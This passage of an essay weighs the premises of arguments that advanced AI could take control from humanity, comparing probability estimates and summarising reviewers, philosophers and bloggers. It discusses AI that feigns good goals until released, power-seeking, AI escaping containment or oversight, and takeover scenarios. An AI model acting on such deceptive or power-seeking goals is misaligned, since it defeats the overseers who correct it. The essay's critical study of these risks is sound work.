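Grace points out that "human values" already covers a range, because people would go on disagreeing even after a lot of reflection. If an AI's goals fall inside that range, a future run by the AI needn't be worse for you than a future run by other people. If you heard such an AI's goals, you might not be able to tell whether they came from an AI or a person. So the speaker has to show that efforts to steer an AI's goals would miss by a lot, not just that they would be imperfect, and nobody knows how large a miss that would take.

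Yudkowsky has argued that getting human values slightly wrong is enough for a catastrophe, because value is fragile. If a description of a good life leaves out boredom, he says, the result might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that we shouldn't expect this kind of mistake from modern systems, because they learn from examples. Someone writing human values down from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a program that learns faces from thousands of photographs almost never leaves out the nose.

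However, Grace also describes how the error could become arbitrarily large. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have learned the right goal until someone releases it. Its real goal could then be almost anything, and you could learn nothing about that goal from its good behavior. Whether the error matters depends heavily on how likely training is to produce such a system, so "nobody knows how to steer them" leaves out the premise the argument depends on most.

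Present systems offer evidence for either side. The reviewer in The Argument notes that an AI will always tell you that two plus two is four, while OpenAI keeps adjusting how much ChatGPT flatters its users without getting it right. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), another review of the book, recalls the Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and flew into a jealous rage at a journalist. By September 2025, she writes, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. She also finds the motives behind recent failures easy to understand, since flattery keeps customers coming back. But she doesn't assume that the methods that curbed Sydney's behavior will work on far more capable systems, so her review shouldn't be cited as evidence that they will.

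### Their goals conflict with ours

In the fifth world, the machines have goals nothing like ours but leave us alone. Grace gives the example of someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them. That person has no reason to spend the game building up a fortune to invest in better chess. Likewise, a machine with short-term goals wouldn't need our planet.

Speakers usually rule this world out by appealing to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Grace illustrates it with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes until energy runs short and each needs all of it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that we could die as a side effect, for example if a machine had another use for the atmosphere's oxygen or wanted to stop anyone from building a rival.

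But "power would be useful" is a weaker claim than "seizing power would be worth the trouble". Grace wants some good romance, and concedes that ruling the universe would help with that if it took no effort. Because it would take an enormous amount, she spends her time on other things. Conquest would presumably be easier for a superhuman machine than for her, and the argument depends on how much easier. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) addresses this weakness by examining the leading defenses of instrumental convergence, and concludes that none of them supports a version strong enough for the argument about power-seeking AI. Direct evidence is scarce because no AI system so far has had a realistic chance to take over the world.

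### The AI wins

In the sixth world there is a conflict, and humans win it. Ball doubts there would be a fight, because he expects customers to reject unsafe AI, but he thinks humans would be well placed to win one. He thinks the things a machine would need to hurt us, such as drones, explosives or viruses, are part of legal and industrial systems that people run. Somebody would notice, and we could destroy the data centers or use our own AI against the machine. Grace imagines AI systems that own no property, can't vote and get no wages, while everyone knows that they would like to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor add that engineers can control a system without perfecting its goals, by monitoring it, installing fail-safes and giving it only the access its job requires.

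The reviewer in The Argument has two answers. The first is that plans to contain something much smarter than you tend to resemble a crowd of five-year-olds planning a raid on the cookies. The second, which I find more persuasive because it involves less science fiction, is that people wouldn't use a perfect cage even if security experts designed one. People all over the world already paste in and run AI-written code without reading it.

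Some of this depends on who ends up with the power that AI creates. Grace expects companies to sell the work of AI systems and human owners to keep the proceeds, so the systems gain little. Anthony Aguirre, in a paper that Import AI (2025) summarizes, expects this to change as the systems become more autonomous. He argues that a tool gives power to its user, but an autonomous AI increasingly absorbs it. Grace also thinks the amount of machine thinking matters, since AI systems that added up to slightly more than one John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but a million civilizations' worth of them probably could.

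Ball suggests that we would have our own AI to fight back with. Kapoor and Narayanan lend this some support by saying that rivals can match the most advanced systems within months. A rogue AI is therefore unlikely to be the only powerful one. But this defense assumes that we can steer most AI systems and that they will reliably do what we want in a crisis.

### Nobody fixes it in time

In the last world, a machine that could one day have beaten us misbehaves while it is still weak. Its developers notice, work out what went wrong and change how they train the next one. Shlegeris and MacAskill both thought the book passed over this stage. Collier thinks the missing assumption is *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it on most or all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. According to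 Collier, that follows only if today's AI is so unlike superintelligence that we can learn nothing useful from studying it. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, and she disagrees.

Recent history supports Collier on this point. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there. Grace adds that a feedback loop in which AI helps make better AI need not be fast, since technology has long helped improve technology without an explosion in progress.

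Even without a sudden leap in AI capability, there are reasons to believe the premise that nobody will fix the problem in time. Developers won't notice a problem that a system hides during testing, and they might notice a problem but not fix it. In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that the first step toward a good outcome was to solve the alignment problem, but the reviewer in The Argument could find no sign in his essay that OpenAI would do this *before* building superintelligence. A speaker can therefore defend the premise by talking about commercial pressure instead of takeoff speed, which makes it a claim about people that most listeners are better able to judge.

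### Testing the finished list

The seven premises can all be true and the conclusion false only in far-fetched cases, such as an asteroid destroying the machines just before they win. Grace offers a different check, which is to apply the whole argument to a familiar case, corporations. They pursue goals that don't match ours, seek power, and can do things that no individual can, yet we don't expect Walmart to end human control of the future. If the premises don't account for this, one is still missing. The seven premises do, because people inside and outside a company can usually restrain it, so the sixth and seventh are false for corporations. The speaker then has to say why they would hold for AI.

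Refuting one of the seven premises defeats this argument but doesn't show that we're safe. For example, Aguirre's worry that AI absorbs power doesn't require the machines to have terrible goals, and neither did Turing's 1951 prediction.

### Words that change their meaning

Some of the hidden premises in the running example come from a word that the speaker uses in one sense to defend the claim and in another to draw the conclusion.

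"Smarter" first means "better at the things we can test", such as mathematics or programming, and there is plenty of evidence for that. But the conclusion follows only if it means "better at getting power".

"Minds" begins as a loose word for programs that solve problems. But every other mind we know wants things, so the listener assumes without noticing that these programs do too, and the speaker never has to argue for it.

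The premise behind the word "steer" is perhaps the easiest to miss. People cite chatbots that flatter users or make things up as evidence that nobody can steer AI. Those chatbots fail to behave exactly as asked. The conclusion depends on a different kind of failure, in which an AI pursues a goal other than the one people intended.

A reader can check whether a word changes meaning partway through an argument by replacing it with one definition throughout. If every sentence is still plausible, the argument doesn't depend on a change in meaning.

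### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon think the standard argument fails this test. Their paper *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reduces it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized the argument, named the *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is true of *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is true of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that somebody else has set.

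Suppose "smarter" means only instrumentally smarter. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens no one, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realize, say, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But a machine that can do that can presumably also ask whether winning at Go is worth killing people for. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could do the first but not the second. If they are right, a machine smart enough to be dangerous is also smart enough to reconsider its goals.

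Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine built to make paperclips might consider whether to care about ecosystems instead, but it could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually produce fewer, so the machine would keep its goal. He allows for odd exceptions, such as when a stronger machine promises it a huge number of paperclips in return for changing its goals. He also leaves partly open whether there are objective moral truths that would change this conclusion.

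In the LessWrong post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon and Müller asked for criticism of their paper. Several replies were about the difference between considering a moral claim and being moved by it. One reader who believes in objective moral truth granted that a superintelligence would discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asked why that would make it stop. Another imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both grow more and more intelligent. It isn't obvious that either would change sides, since neither chose a side by reasoning. A third pointed out that most people who worry about AI say that it *could* escape our control, not that it definitely would. Cannon and Müller accepted that they had meant "definitely" and that the argument perhaps doesn't need it. Their paper had already ended by admitting that they could be wrong and that the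 question deserves more work.

The replies rescue the running example, provided that "smarter" means "better at achieving goals" throughout. But they only show that a very intelligent machine *can* keep a terrible goal. The argument also requires that such machines probably *will* have one, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk slide from the first claim to the second. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the first claim as unrealistic, arguing that intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs and so always comes with values. Even if that is right, a creature whose values come from what it needs to survive may not be friendly to anything that competes with it.

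### Putting a premise back

No short case has room for all seven premises, and most listeners already accept some of them, so extra words are most useful on the premise your listener is most likely to doubt. If they picture AI as a better ChatGPT, the running example might become "Companies are building AI that pursues its own plans, and nobody can reliably choose what it will want." That is only a few words longer, and it lets the listener see what to disagree with. The plain wordings in the table are unhedged, so they need a "probably" or "might" wherever you think a claim is only likely or possible.

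| Premise | Wording that hides it | Wording that states it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will succeed | "Companies are building..." | "Companies will actually build AI that outperforms us." |
| Being smarter brings power | "...smarter than us" | "It will be better than us at gaining money and influence." |
| The AI has goals of its own | "...minds" | "It will pursue its own long-term goals without anyone asking." |
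| The gap in steering matters | "Nobody knows how to steer them" | "Its goals will be very different from the ones we intended." |
| The goals conflict with ours | "It won't share our values" | "Getting what it wants will mean taking control from us." |
| The AI wins | "We'd be up against a superior intelligence" | "If it tries to take control, we won't be able to stop it." |
| Nobody fixes it in time | "We only get one shot" | "We won't find and fix the problem before it's too late." |

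## Checking whether fewer premises make a stronger argument

Stating a hidden premise doesn't weaken a short argument, even though it gives listeners one more thing to doubt, because the argument relied on that premise all along. Leaving the premise unsaid makes the argument shorter but no stronger. To strengthen the argument by removing a premise, a speaker has to find a version that works without it.

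### Seven premises at 90 percent

Suppose you are 90 percent sure of the first of the seven premises from the last section, and 90 percent sure of each later premise if all the ones before it are true. The probability that all seven are true is then 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48. So you could find every premise very likely and still think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is false.

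Packing the seven premises into two sentences, like the two halves of the running example, doesn't change the content, so the probability is still 0.48. If the doubt is split equally between the two sentences, each has a probability of about 0.69. But a listener who finds both sentences plausible may give each 0.9 and arrive at 0.81. The difference between 0.48 and 0.81 comes entirely from the wording, and it would disappear if someone asked about one of the missing premises.

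The following argument really does need fewer premises. Suppose people hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems make them well, and then find that they can't take the decisions back. This requires four of the original premises: companies succeed in building such systems, being smarter brings power, humans can't regain control, and nobody fixes the problem in time. It doesn't require the three premises about the machines' goals. Four premises at 0.9 each give about 0.66. The argument may also need a new premise, that people will be willing to hand over the decisions. With that fifth premise at 0.9, the figure is 0.59, which is still better than the 0.48 for the original seven.

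How sure you are of each premise matters more than how many there are. *The Basic Case For Doom*, a deliberately brief blog post, argues in four steps that we will build superintelligent AI, it will have long-term goals, we won't be able to give it the goals we want, and it will then kill everyone or do something similarly bad. Four steps at 90 percent each give about 66 percent, but at 50 percent each they give about 6 percent. The blogger's own figures are 50, 60, 30 and 70 percent, which also come to about 6 percent. But the 50 percent is the chance of superintelligence within a decade, while the post's conclusion is about the next few decades. Raising that step to 90 percent for the longer period brings the total to about 11 percent. One commenter put the same step below 10 percent for the next decade, which with the blogger's other figures gives less than 1.3 percent.

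The blogger asks readers whether any of the steps seems ridiculous. That's a good test for the post's conclusion, that there is a "non-trivial chance" of AI killing everyone. It would be a poor test if the conclusion were that AI will probably kill everyone, because four claims can each be far from ridiculous and still be very unlikely to all be true.

### The demand for two sentences

Some sceptics treat brevity as a requirement. Logan Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, puts the chance of doom at 2 to 20 percent. He says that anyone who wants to move him away from expert opinion needs an argument that fits in a sentence or two, with every claim either self-evident or backed by evidence. His reason is that a longer argument has more details that have to be true. He ignores long lists of worries altogether, because he could write an equally long list of reasons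 for optimism. He counts all the short arguments together as one bit of evidence, which means that they double the odds. By his reckoning this takes him from 13 percent, the figure on a prediction market, to 30 percent. (It should be 23 percent, since odds of 13 to 87 become 26 to 87.)

He gives an example of the kind of argument he wants. Experts think nuclear power costs more than solar, but he thinks they are wrong, because regulators require nuclear plants to be "as safe as possible", which stops nuclear power from ever being cheaper than its rivals. He likes this argument because someone who disagrees can ask a factual question, such as what fraction of the cost comes from regulation. But the argument fits in two sentences only because it leaves out the premise that this fraction is large enough to matter. If it is small, nuclear power would be more expensive even without the regulation.

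One commenter replied that an argument's length depends largely on which premises the speaker and listener already share, so a newcomer needs a much longer version than a colleague does. They added that much of a long argument only clarifies which claim the speaker is making, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Another commenter imagined a complete version of each argument, which states everything the conclusion needs and nothing else. In their view, that version determines how likely the argument is to be right, even if the speaker leaves most of it unsaid. They thought Zoellner was right, though not quite for his own reasons, because the complete argument for doom has many steps and some aren't very probable.

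The first commenter also tried to meet the demand, with the short argument that AI won't have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give AI any particular set of values and most of the people building it don't see this as a real problem. The commenter called this self-evidently true. The second commenter answered that this argument skipped 99 percent of the complete one, including whether AI systems will be driven by values at all.

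Arguments that are complete in two sentences seem to be rare on any side of this debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down statements about AI risk into conclusions and premises. Most of the arguments had four to seven premises, with a median of five, and 76 percent of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. The researchers supplied those premises themselves, assuming that the speaker's reasoning was coherent. If five independent premises each have a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.59. Zoellner's rule is useful for getting people to speak plainly, but using it to judge which claims are true favors people who leave premises out.

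### What Chalmers asked for

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do what human minds can do.) Bensinger replied with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He said that people's actual reasons aren't a crisp deduction. Many lines of evidence have changed their minds, and different evidence mattered most to different people.

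In a detective's case, a fingerprint, a phone record and a witness each make it more likely that the suspect is guilty, and the case can still hold without the witness. But if the detective's theory requires the suspect to have been in town, known the alarm code and owned a car, each requirement is another way for the theory to be wrong. Bensinger is saying that his reasons are more like the fingerprint and the phone record, so adding more makes his conclusion more likely.

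He wrote out a structured argument anyway, so that people could say which premise they wanted to discuss. It is about AI with the basic ability to reason about all the hard sciences as well as a human, and in plain words its five premises are:

- Such AIs will by default want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
- By default, they won't value it.
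- Developers will by default make them capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
- If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, the three claims above make it very likely that early AIs of this kind will kill everyone.
- Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

The fourth premise only connects the others, so the argument depends mostly on the remaining four. Bensinger can legitimately leave out the premise that companies will succeed in inventing this kind of AI, because his conclusion is only about what happens once somebody has invented it.

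He does something similar with the word "goals". A system has goals in his sense if it steers toward outcomes at all. It needn't have a model of itself, pursue only one goal or keep the same goal over time. His list of things the premise doesn't require is long, but each item makes the argument stronger by removing a way for the premise to be false. Cutting the list to save space would make the argument easier to attack.

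However, his premises can be split into smaller ones. For the first, he argues separately that these AIs will act as if they had goals, that most goals would lead an AI to kill everyone if it could do so easily and reliably, and that even the most careful developers will probably fail to prevent this. Whether the argument has five premises or ten depends largely on how he lays it out, so having few premises isn't much of an advantage.

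Bensinger also uses phrases like "very likely" and "as a strong default" instead of numbers. If each of the four working premises has a probability of 0.9, they multiply to about 0.66, which most people wouldn't call very likely. To reach 0.9, they would have to average about 0.97. He can answer that his confidence comes from the whole body of evidence, not from this list. People form most of their beliefs that way, but a listener who doesn't know the evidence then has little to check.

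### Splitting a claim into stages

Yudkowsky distrusts this style of calculation. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates why with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast about Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, so at most 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had got through four of them. By Silver's method, his chance of getting through the remaining two was then 25 percent, while prediction markets put it at 75.

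A calculation like Silver's can go wrong in several ways. The forecaster has to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had already happened, which is hard to do fully. Someone who had watched Trump win four stages would have changed their mind about Republican voters, but someone who only imagines it usually doesn't change it enough. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never happened. And because people avoid probabilities near 100%, a sceptic can push the final probability as low as they like by adding stages.

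If you are 90 percent sure of each of the seven premises without assuming the others are true, the chance that all seven are true could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. It would be 90 percent if they were all true or all false together, 48 percent if they were independent, and 30 percent if no two of them could be false at once. The premises about AI seem to be connected. Careless developers, for example, would be more likely to get an AI's goals badly wrong, to leave it unguarded, and to miss the problem until too late. So someone who multiplies offhand estimates will probably get a figure that's too low. The product also covers only one route to disaster, so the overall chance of disaster may be higher.

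But Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that nobody should use the method. One famous miss by Silver doesn't show how often such forecasts fail, and Arbital allows that a low initial estimate for Trump might have been reasonable. If the probabilities take the earlier stages into account, multiplying them is correct, and splitting a claim more finely can't change the answer. The errors come from people's estimates. An argument in seven equal steps that deserves 0.9 overall needs about 0.985 at each step, and hardly anyone gives estimates like that. Someone who refuses to multiply can easily give seven premises 0.9 each and the conclusion 0.9 as well, without noticing that this is consistent only if the premises are nearly always true or false together. It is better to estimate the conclusion directly too and, if the two figures disagree, work out which one to change.

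### An argument with two premises

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, get the argument down to two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then ask how each premise could be false, and find two main ways for each. They call these four possibilities survival stories, and raise difficulties for every one:

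- *Technical plateau.* The science turns out to be too hard. They reply that AI could help to improve AI, and that millions of merely human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be dangerous enough.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research. But the world doesn't agree that AI is an existential threat, the rewards for building it are huge, and anyone who stops alone leaves their rivals to carry on. They think a serious accident might bring about a ban, as the one at Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States.
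- *Alignment.* Powerful AI has no wish to destroy us. It would only have to be indifferent to us, which sounds easy, but it would still compete with us for resources and for control. If it simply flew off into space, AI companies would go back to work on systems they could use.
- *Oversight.* We reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy us. But every safety measure depends on something that can fail, such as a tired supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over time.

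The first premise contains the claims that the science will work and that nobody will successfully ban it, and the second contains nearly all the claims about goals, conflict and who wins. All seven premises from the last section are still there, so shortening the argument this way doesn't change its strength. The philosophers would presumably agree, since they spend most of the paper unpacking the two premises.

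In this argument, "destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world where AI governs and people otherwise run their own lives. The argument covers a few thousand years, which makes its premises much easier to defend. An objection like "present methods can't plan" may hold for a few decades, but few people would count on it for millennia. A ban would have to last just as long. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, humanity would face about a 3 percent risk over thirty years and about a 95 percent risk over three thousand. A listener who hears "AI will destroy humanity" probably thinks of their own lifetime or their children's, so a speaker who uses this argument should mention the time span.

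### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues start with the ways to survive because they want to put the burden of proof on the sceptic. A sceptic can naturally respond to a list of steps to disaster by calling each step speculative. But each way to survive is speculative too, and when the argument starts there, the sceptic has to defend one.

The framing greatly affects the numbers. A cautious person might give every speculative claim about the future the same modest probability, whichever side it favors. The table shows the chance of disaster they would get from four such claims, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones turned out in the way that leads to disaster.

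| Chance they give each claim | If the claims are steps to disaster | If the claims are ways to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 66% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 41% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 66% | 0.01% |

Disaster requires every step in the middle column to happen and every way of surviving in the right-hand column to fail. Consistent beliefs give the same answer both ways, because a 20 percent chance that alignment fails is an 80 percent chance that it works. But a person who says "20 percent" to anything that sounds like speculation gets a 0.16 percent chance of disaster from the middle column and a 41 percent chance from the right-hand column. Someone making a short case can exploit this in either direction. "Tell me how we survive" and "tell me how it kills us" both sound like fair challenges, but whoever has to answer starts at a disadvantage.

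The philosophers argue that it takes a lot of optimism to keep the risk low. If you think there is at most an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus saves us, you have to be at least 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the chance of destruction under 5 percent. These figures sound demanding only because they combine four survival stories into two pairs. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 53 percent chance also ends up just below 5 percent, which is not wildly optimistic. The difficulties the philosophers raise may still justify going well below 53 percent on some of the stories, but then those difficulties support the conclusion, and the 80 and 75 percent figures add nothing to them.

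In a reply in the same journal, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) points out that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. For example, there might be many superhuman AIs, with the friendly ones keeping the others in check. Adding a fifth story with a 50 percent chance would cut the moderate estimate from 6.25 to about 3 percent. He therefore treats the estimate from survival stories as an upper bound on the risk, and the estimate from the usual list of steps to disaster as a lower bound, since that list can miss other routes to disaster. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a better party, and say such a list usually covers what happens. But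 people know those reasons from going to many parties, and nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence.

The estimate may not be an upper bound either. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh questions whether one success is enough to keep us safe. Even if AI stopped improving, societies that relied on it everywhere could slowly become fragile, as banks did before the financial crisis, until a shock brought them down. The philosophers reply that AI capable of causing extinction in this way would be too powerful to count as a technical plateau. That definition makes a plateau harder to reach, so a reader who gave it 50 percent with ordinary stagnation in mind would need to lower the figure.

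Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the philosophers haven't substantiated their claim that powerful AI will enter into destructive conflict with us. They agree that countries have conflicting goals without wiping each other out, but reply that deterrence works between rivals of comparable power. They also say they don't have to prove that such a conflict will happen, because their argument requires only a real chance that alignment fails. This is a good answer if the conclusion is "the risk is significant", but anyone who uses the same two premises to conclude that AI *will* destroy humanity still has to answer Svarc's objection.

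Neither side has a special burden as far as probability goes, since the chance of disaster and the chance of survival add up to one. One person who replied to Zoellner thought the arguments for survival were just as incomplete as the arguments for doom, and put the long-run chance of doom near 50 percent for lack of evidence either way. Another commenter objected that with this attitude you would worry about every conceivable danger. The 50 percent figure also depends on where you start. Someone who knows nothing could give doom 50 percent, or could give each of the four survival stories 50 percent and arrive at 6.25 percent for doom, with no reason to prefer either starting point.

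The burden of proof makes more sense as a rule about who has to show what before acting. People put this burden on drug companies because patients would bear the harm, and similar reasoning applies to AI companies. But this reasoning adds a premise about fairness and stakes, and a speaker who relies on it should state it, as Shlegeris does.

The speaker should also say how much the companies have to prove. Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. If a government applies the principle to one slightly more advanced system at a time, each will probably pass, because each adds only a little risk and brings benefits. The same principle might forbid the whole series of systems if the government considered them together. So a company could meet the demand to "prove it's safe" for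 each new model, every few months, while the total risk keeps growing.

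## Choosing which argument to shorten

An argument about people handing decisions over to AI doesn't need the three premises about the AI's goals. Several writers have looked for other versions that assume as little as possible, and five of these are worth comparing because each author left out something different.

*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* reduces the usual argument to four premises: somebody can build AI that could disempower humanity, somebody will build it, some of that AI will be misaligned, and the misaligned AI will try to take power.

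### Five minimal cases

- Alex Flint, an independent researcher, published *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* in 2021. Every powerful system today, such as the courts or Google's search engine, has humans as building blocks, but people may soon build powerful systems that don't. They will improve these systems bit by bit, so human power will grow quickly, and quick gains in human power have historically raised existential risk.
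- Reardon, who writes a newsletter, calls his version *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*. Nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate change all came from intelligence, and AI will scale intelligence up rapidly and vastly. So anyone who thinks those are existential risks should think the same of advanced AI, unless there's reason to expect AI to favor defense.
- Lovre, another blogger, offers two premises in *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*. AI will probably bring more change in a short time than there has been since the dawn of our species, and people find rapid, dramatic change hard to steer. So the change could turn out to be terrible for human flourishing.
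- Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, the text of a talk by a scientist at the Astera Institute, locates the danger in the power that superintelligence confers, whether humans or runaway machines wield it. A system that understands reality deeply enough to bring huge benefits will also uncover dangerous truths. Guardrails on one system won't contain them, because other people will build systems without guardrails.
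- Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, argues that tech companies are building intelligences that will outdo humans at almost every task of economic or military importance, and that many will be goal-seeking minds acting in the real world. Nobody can specify what these minds will want or verify what they'll do. This can all end very badly.

| Case | Leaves out | Adds | Conclusion | Remedy |
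|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | Machines' goals, speed of takeoff, humans losing power | Fast gains in human power will go on raising existential risk | Cause for concern, which nobody is fully dealing with | Coordinate the pace of rollout |
| Reardon | Machines' goals, loss of control | AI resembles human intelligence and won't favor defense | A prima facie case for worry | Only caution about scaling up |
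| Lovre | Any particular source of danger | Change on a scale humans have never seen | Disaster is possible, with no likelihood given | A saner civilization that understands the technology |
| Nielsen | Whether machines escape control | Cheap ways to cause ruin exist and will spread faster than governance adapts | Deep concern | Defensive technology and institutions outside the AI companies |
| Linch | Consciousness, malice, exact dates | Slightly different goals are enough for disaster | It can end very badly | Regulation, safety research, an international slowdown or pause |

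Only Linch's case shortens the usual argument. The other four use premises about history, weapons and institutions instead of premises about machines. This suits listeners who have no idea what goals a machine might have but do have views about nuclear weapons. Whether it makes the argument stronger depends on how good the new premises are.

### Premises about speed

Flint leaves AI out to avoid arguing in a circle, and points out that existential risk is still far higher than it was a few thousand years ago because humans have gained power since. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth, social influence and the ability to remake the physical world. The teenager might benefit from the same power if it came slowly, along with some wisdom.

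Flint's historical evidence, though, shows that risk rose as power rose, which would still matter if AI took five centuries to arrive. The claim that *speed* is dangerous rests mostly on the teenager example. The ten thousand years of history also provide less evidence than they seem to, since most of the rise in risk comes from a few recent inventions, above all nuclear weapons. Flint allows that rapid gains in power have sometimes reduced existential risk, and claims only that they increase it by default.

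Lovre also starts from speed, but with a much bigger claim: "More change in a short time than since the dawn of our species". The claim is short, but anyone who expects AI to be roughly as important as electricity will stop following the argument there. The conclusion hardly needs such a big claim, since almost any large change could go badly. Lovre's title refers to "nontrivial danger", meaning a risk big enough to care about, and showing that a bad outcome is possible doesn't establish that. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since Lovre thinks precise estimates of the chance of doom distract people. But a listener could reasonably ask how likely a bad outcome is, and the argument gives no answer.

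### Premises about attack and defense

Reardon's first sentence works very well on people who already accept its condition, but someone who thinks nuclear war would be horrible but survivable can ignore the rest. His subtitle also describes AI risk as all the other man-made risks "only faster". If humans would have invented the same weapons eventually, AI brings the danger forward without making it greater, unless having less time to prepare makes things worse. So Reardon's argument needs something like Flint's premise about speed.

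Nielsen has a better answer. He argues that AI might discover things humans would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", meaning a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity, or of killing more than 90 percent of people. Nick Bostrom calls the idea that such a technology exists the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Grace's outline of the long argument also allows that minds only mildly beyond ours might come across "highly destructive ideas", but she treats this as one of several ways an AI could win. Nielsen makes it the center of the argument, and in his version a human could just as well be the one who uses the idea.

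Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin yet, so Nielsen discusses candidates, including an engineered virus and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. Scientists who had been working toward them recently published a warning and stopped. Nielsen also mentions Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb.

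As evidence that somebody would use such a recipe, Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to a historian he cites, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. A sceptic can take this as a sign that such groups usually fail, while Nielsen can take it as a sign that they have the motive and lack only the competence, which AI could supply. On guardrails, he cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

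So Nielsen needs at least five premises: somebody builds superintelligence; a recipe for ruin exists and the AI can find it; systems without guardrails spread; somebody uses one to cause ruin; and institutions react too slowly. The usual argument has seven, not many more, and Nielsen's second premise is very uncertain. One forum reader of *ASI existential risk* thought that no plausible technology apart from biotechnology and nanotechnology could be a recipe for ruin. Another thought the essay left out a danger that needs no new weapon, in which AI systems running ordinary robots and much of our infrastructure collude to cut off what people need to live.

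Nielsen's case is more useful as an addition to the usual argument than as a replacement. If the chance of an AI takeover is 5 percent, and the chance that a human finds and uses a recipe for ruin is 5 percent if there is no takeover, the total risk is nearly 10 percent. Nielsen complains that many people reject the idea of rogue AI and then wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk left. But he uses "xrisk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people rather than everyone. Anyone who borrows his argument should say whether they mean a disaster of that size or the end of humanity.

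### Linch keeps the goals

Linch spends much of his piece on the premise the other four authors avoid, that AI will have goals. His best argument for it is the familiar commercial one. In his example, a superhuman adviser that tells you how to run a factory is useful, but an AI that runs the factory, hires and fires the staff and manages the robots is more useful. The premise has become easier to believe since Flint's essay. Flint wrote in a later review of the essay that his arguments fitted models like GPT-3 much more cleanly than arguments about agency did, but companies now sell coding agents that carry out whole projects on their own.

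Linch is less convincing when he says that disaster only requires very capable AIs that want things "slightly different from what we want" and act on it. As Grace argued, the size of the difference matters a great deal, and "slightly" makes the most doubtful premise look like the easiest to accept.

The strength of his conclusion also varies. In the fourth step, he says things "can" end very badly, but in his closing summary the default outcome of sharing the world with such beings is that "you don't get what you want". One reader, who was planning a refutation, praised the word "can" as a move toward moderation. Linch replied that he had deliberately dropped many of his usual hedges because he thought the piece would be more pleasant to read without them.

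### Does assuming less mean saying less?

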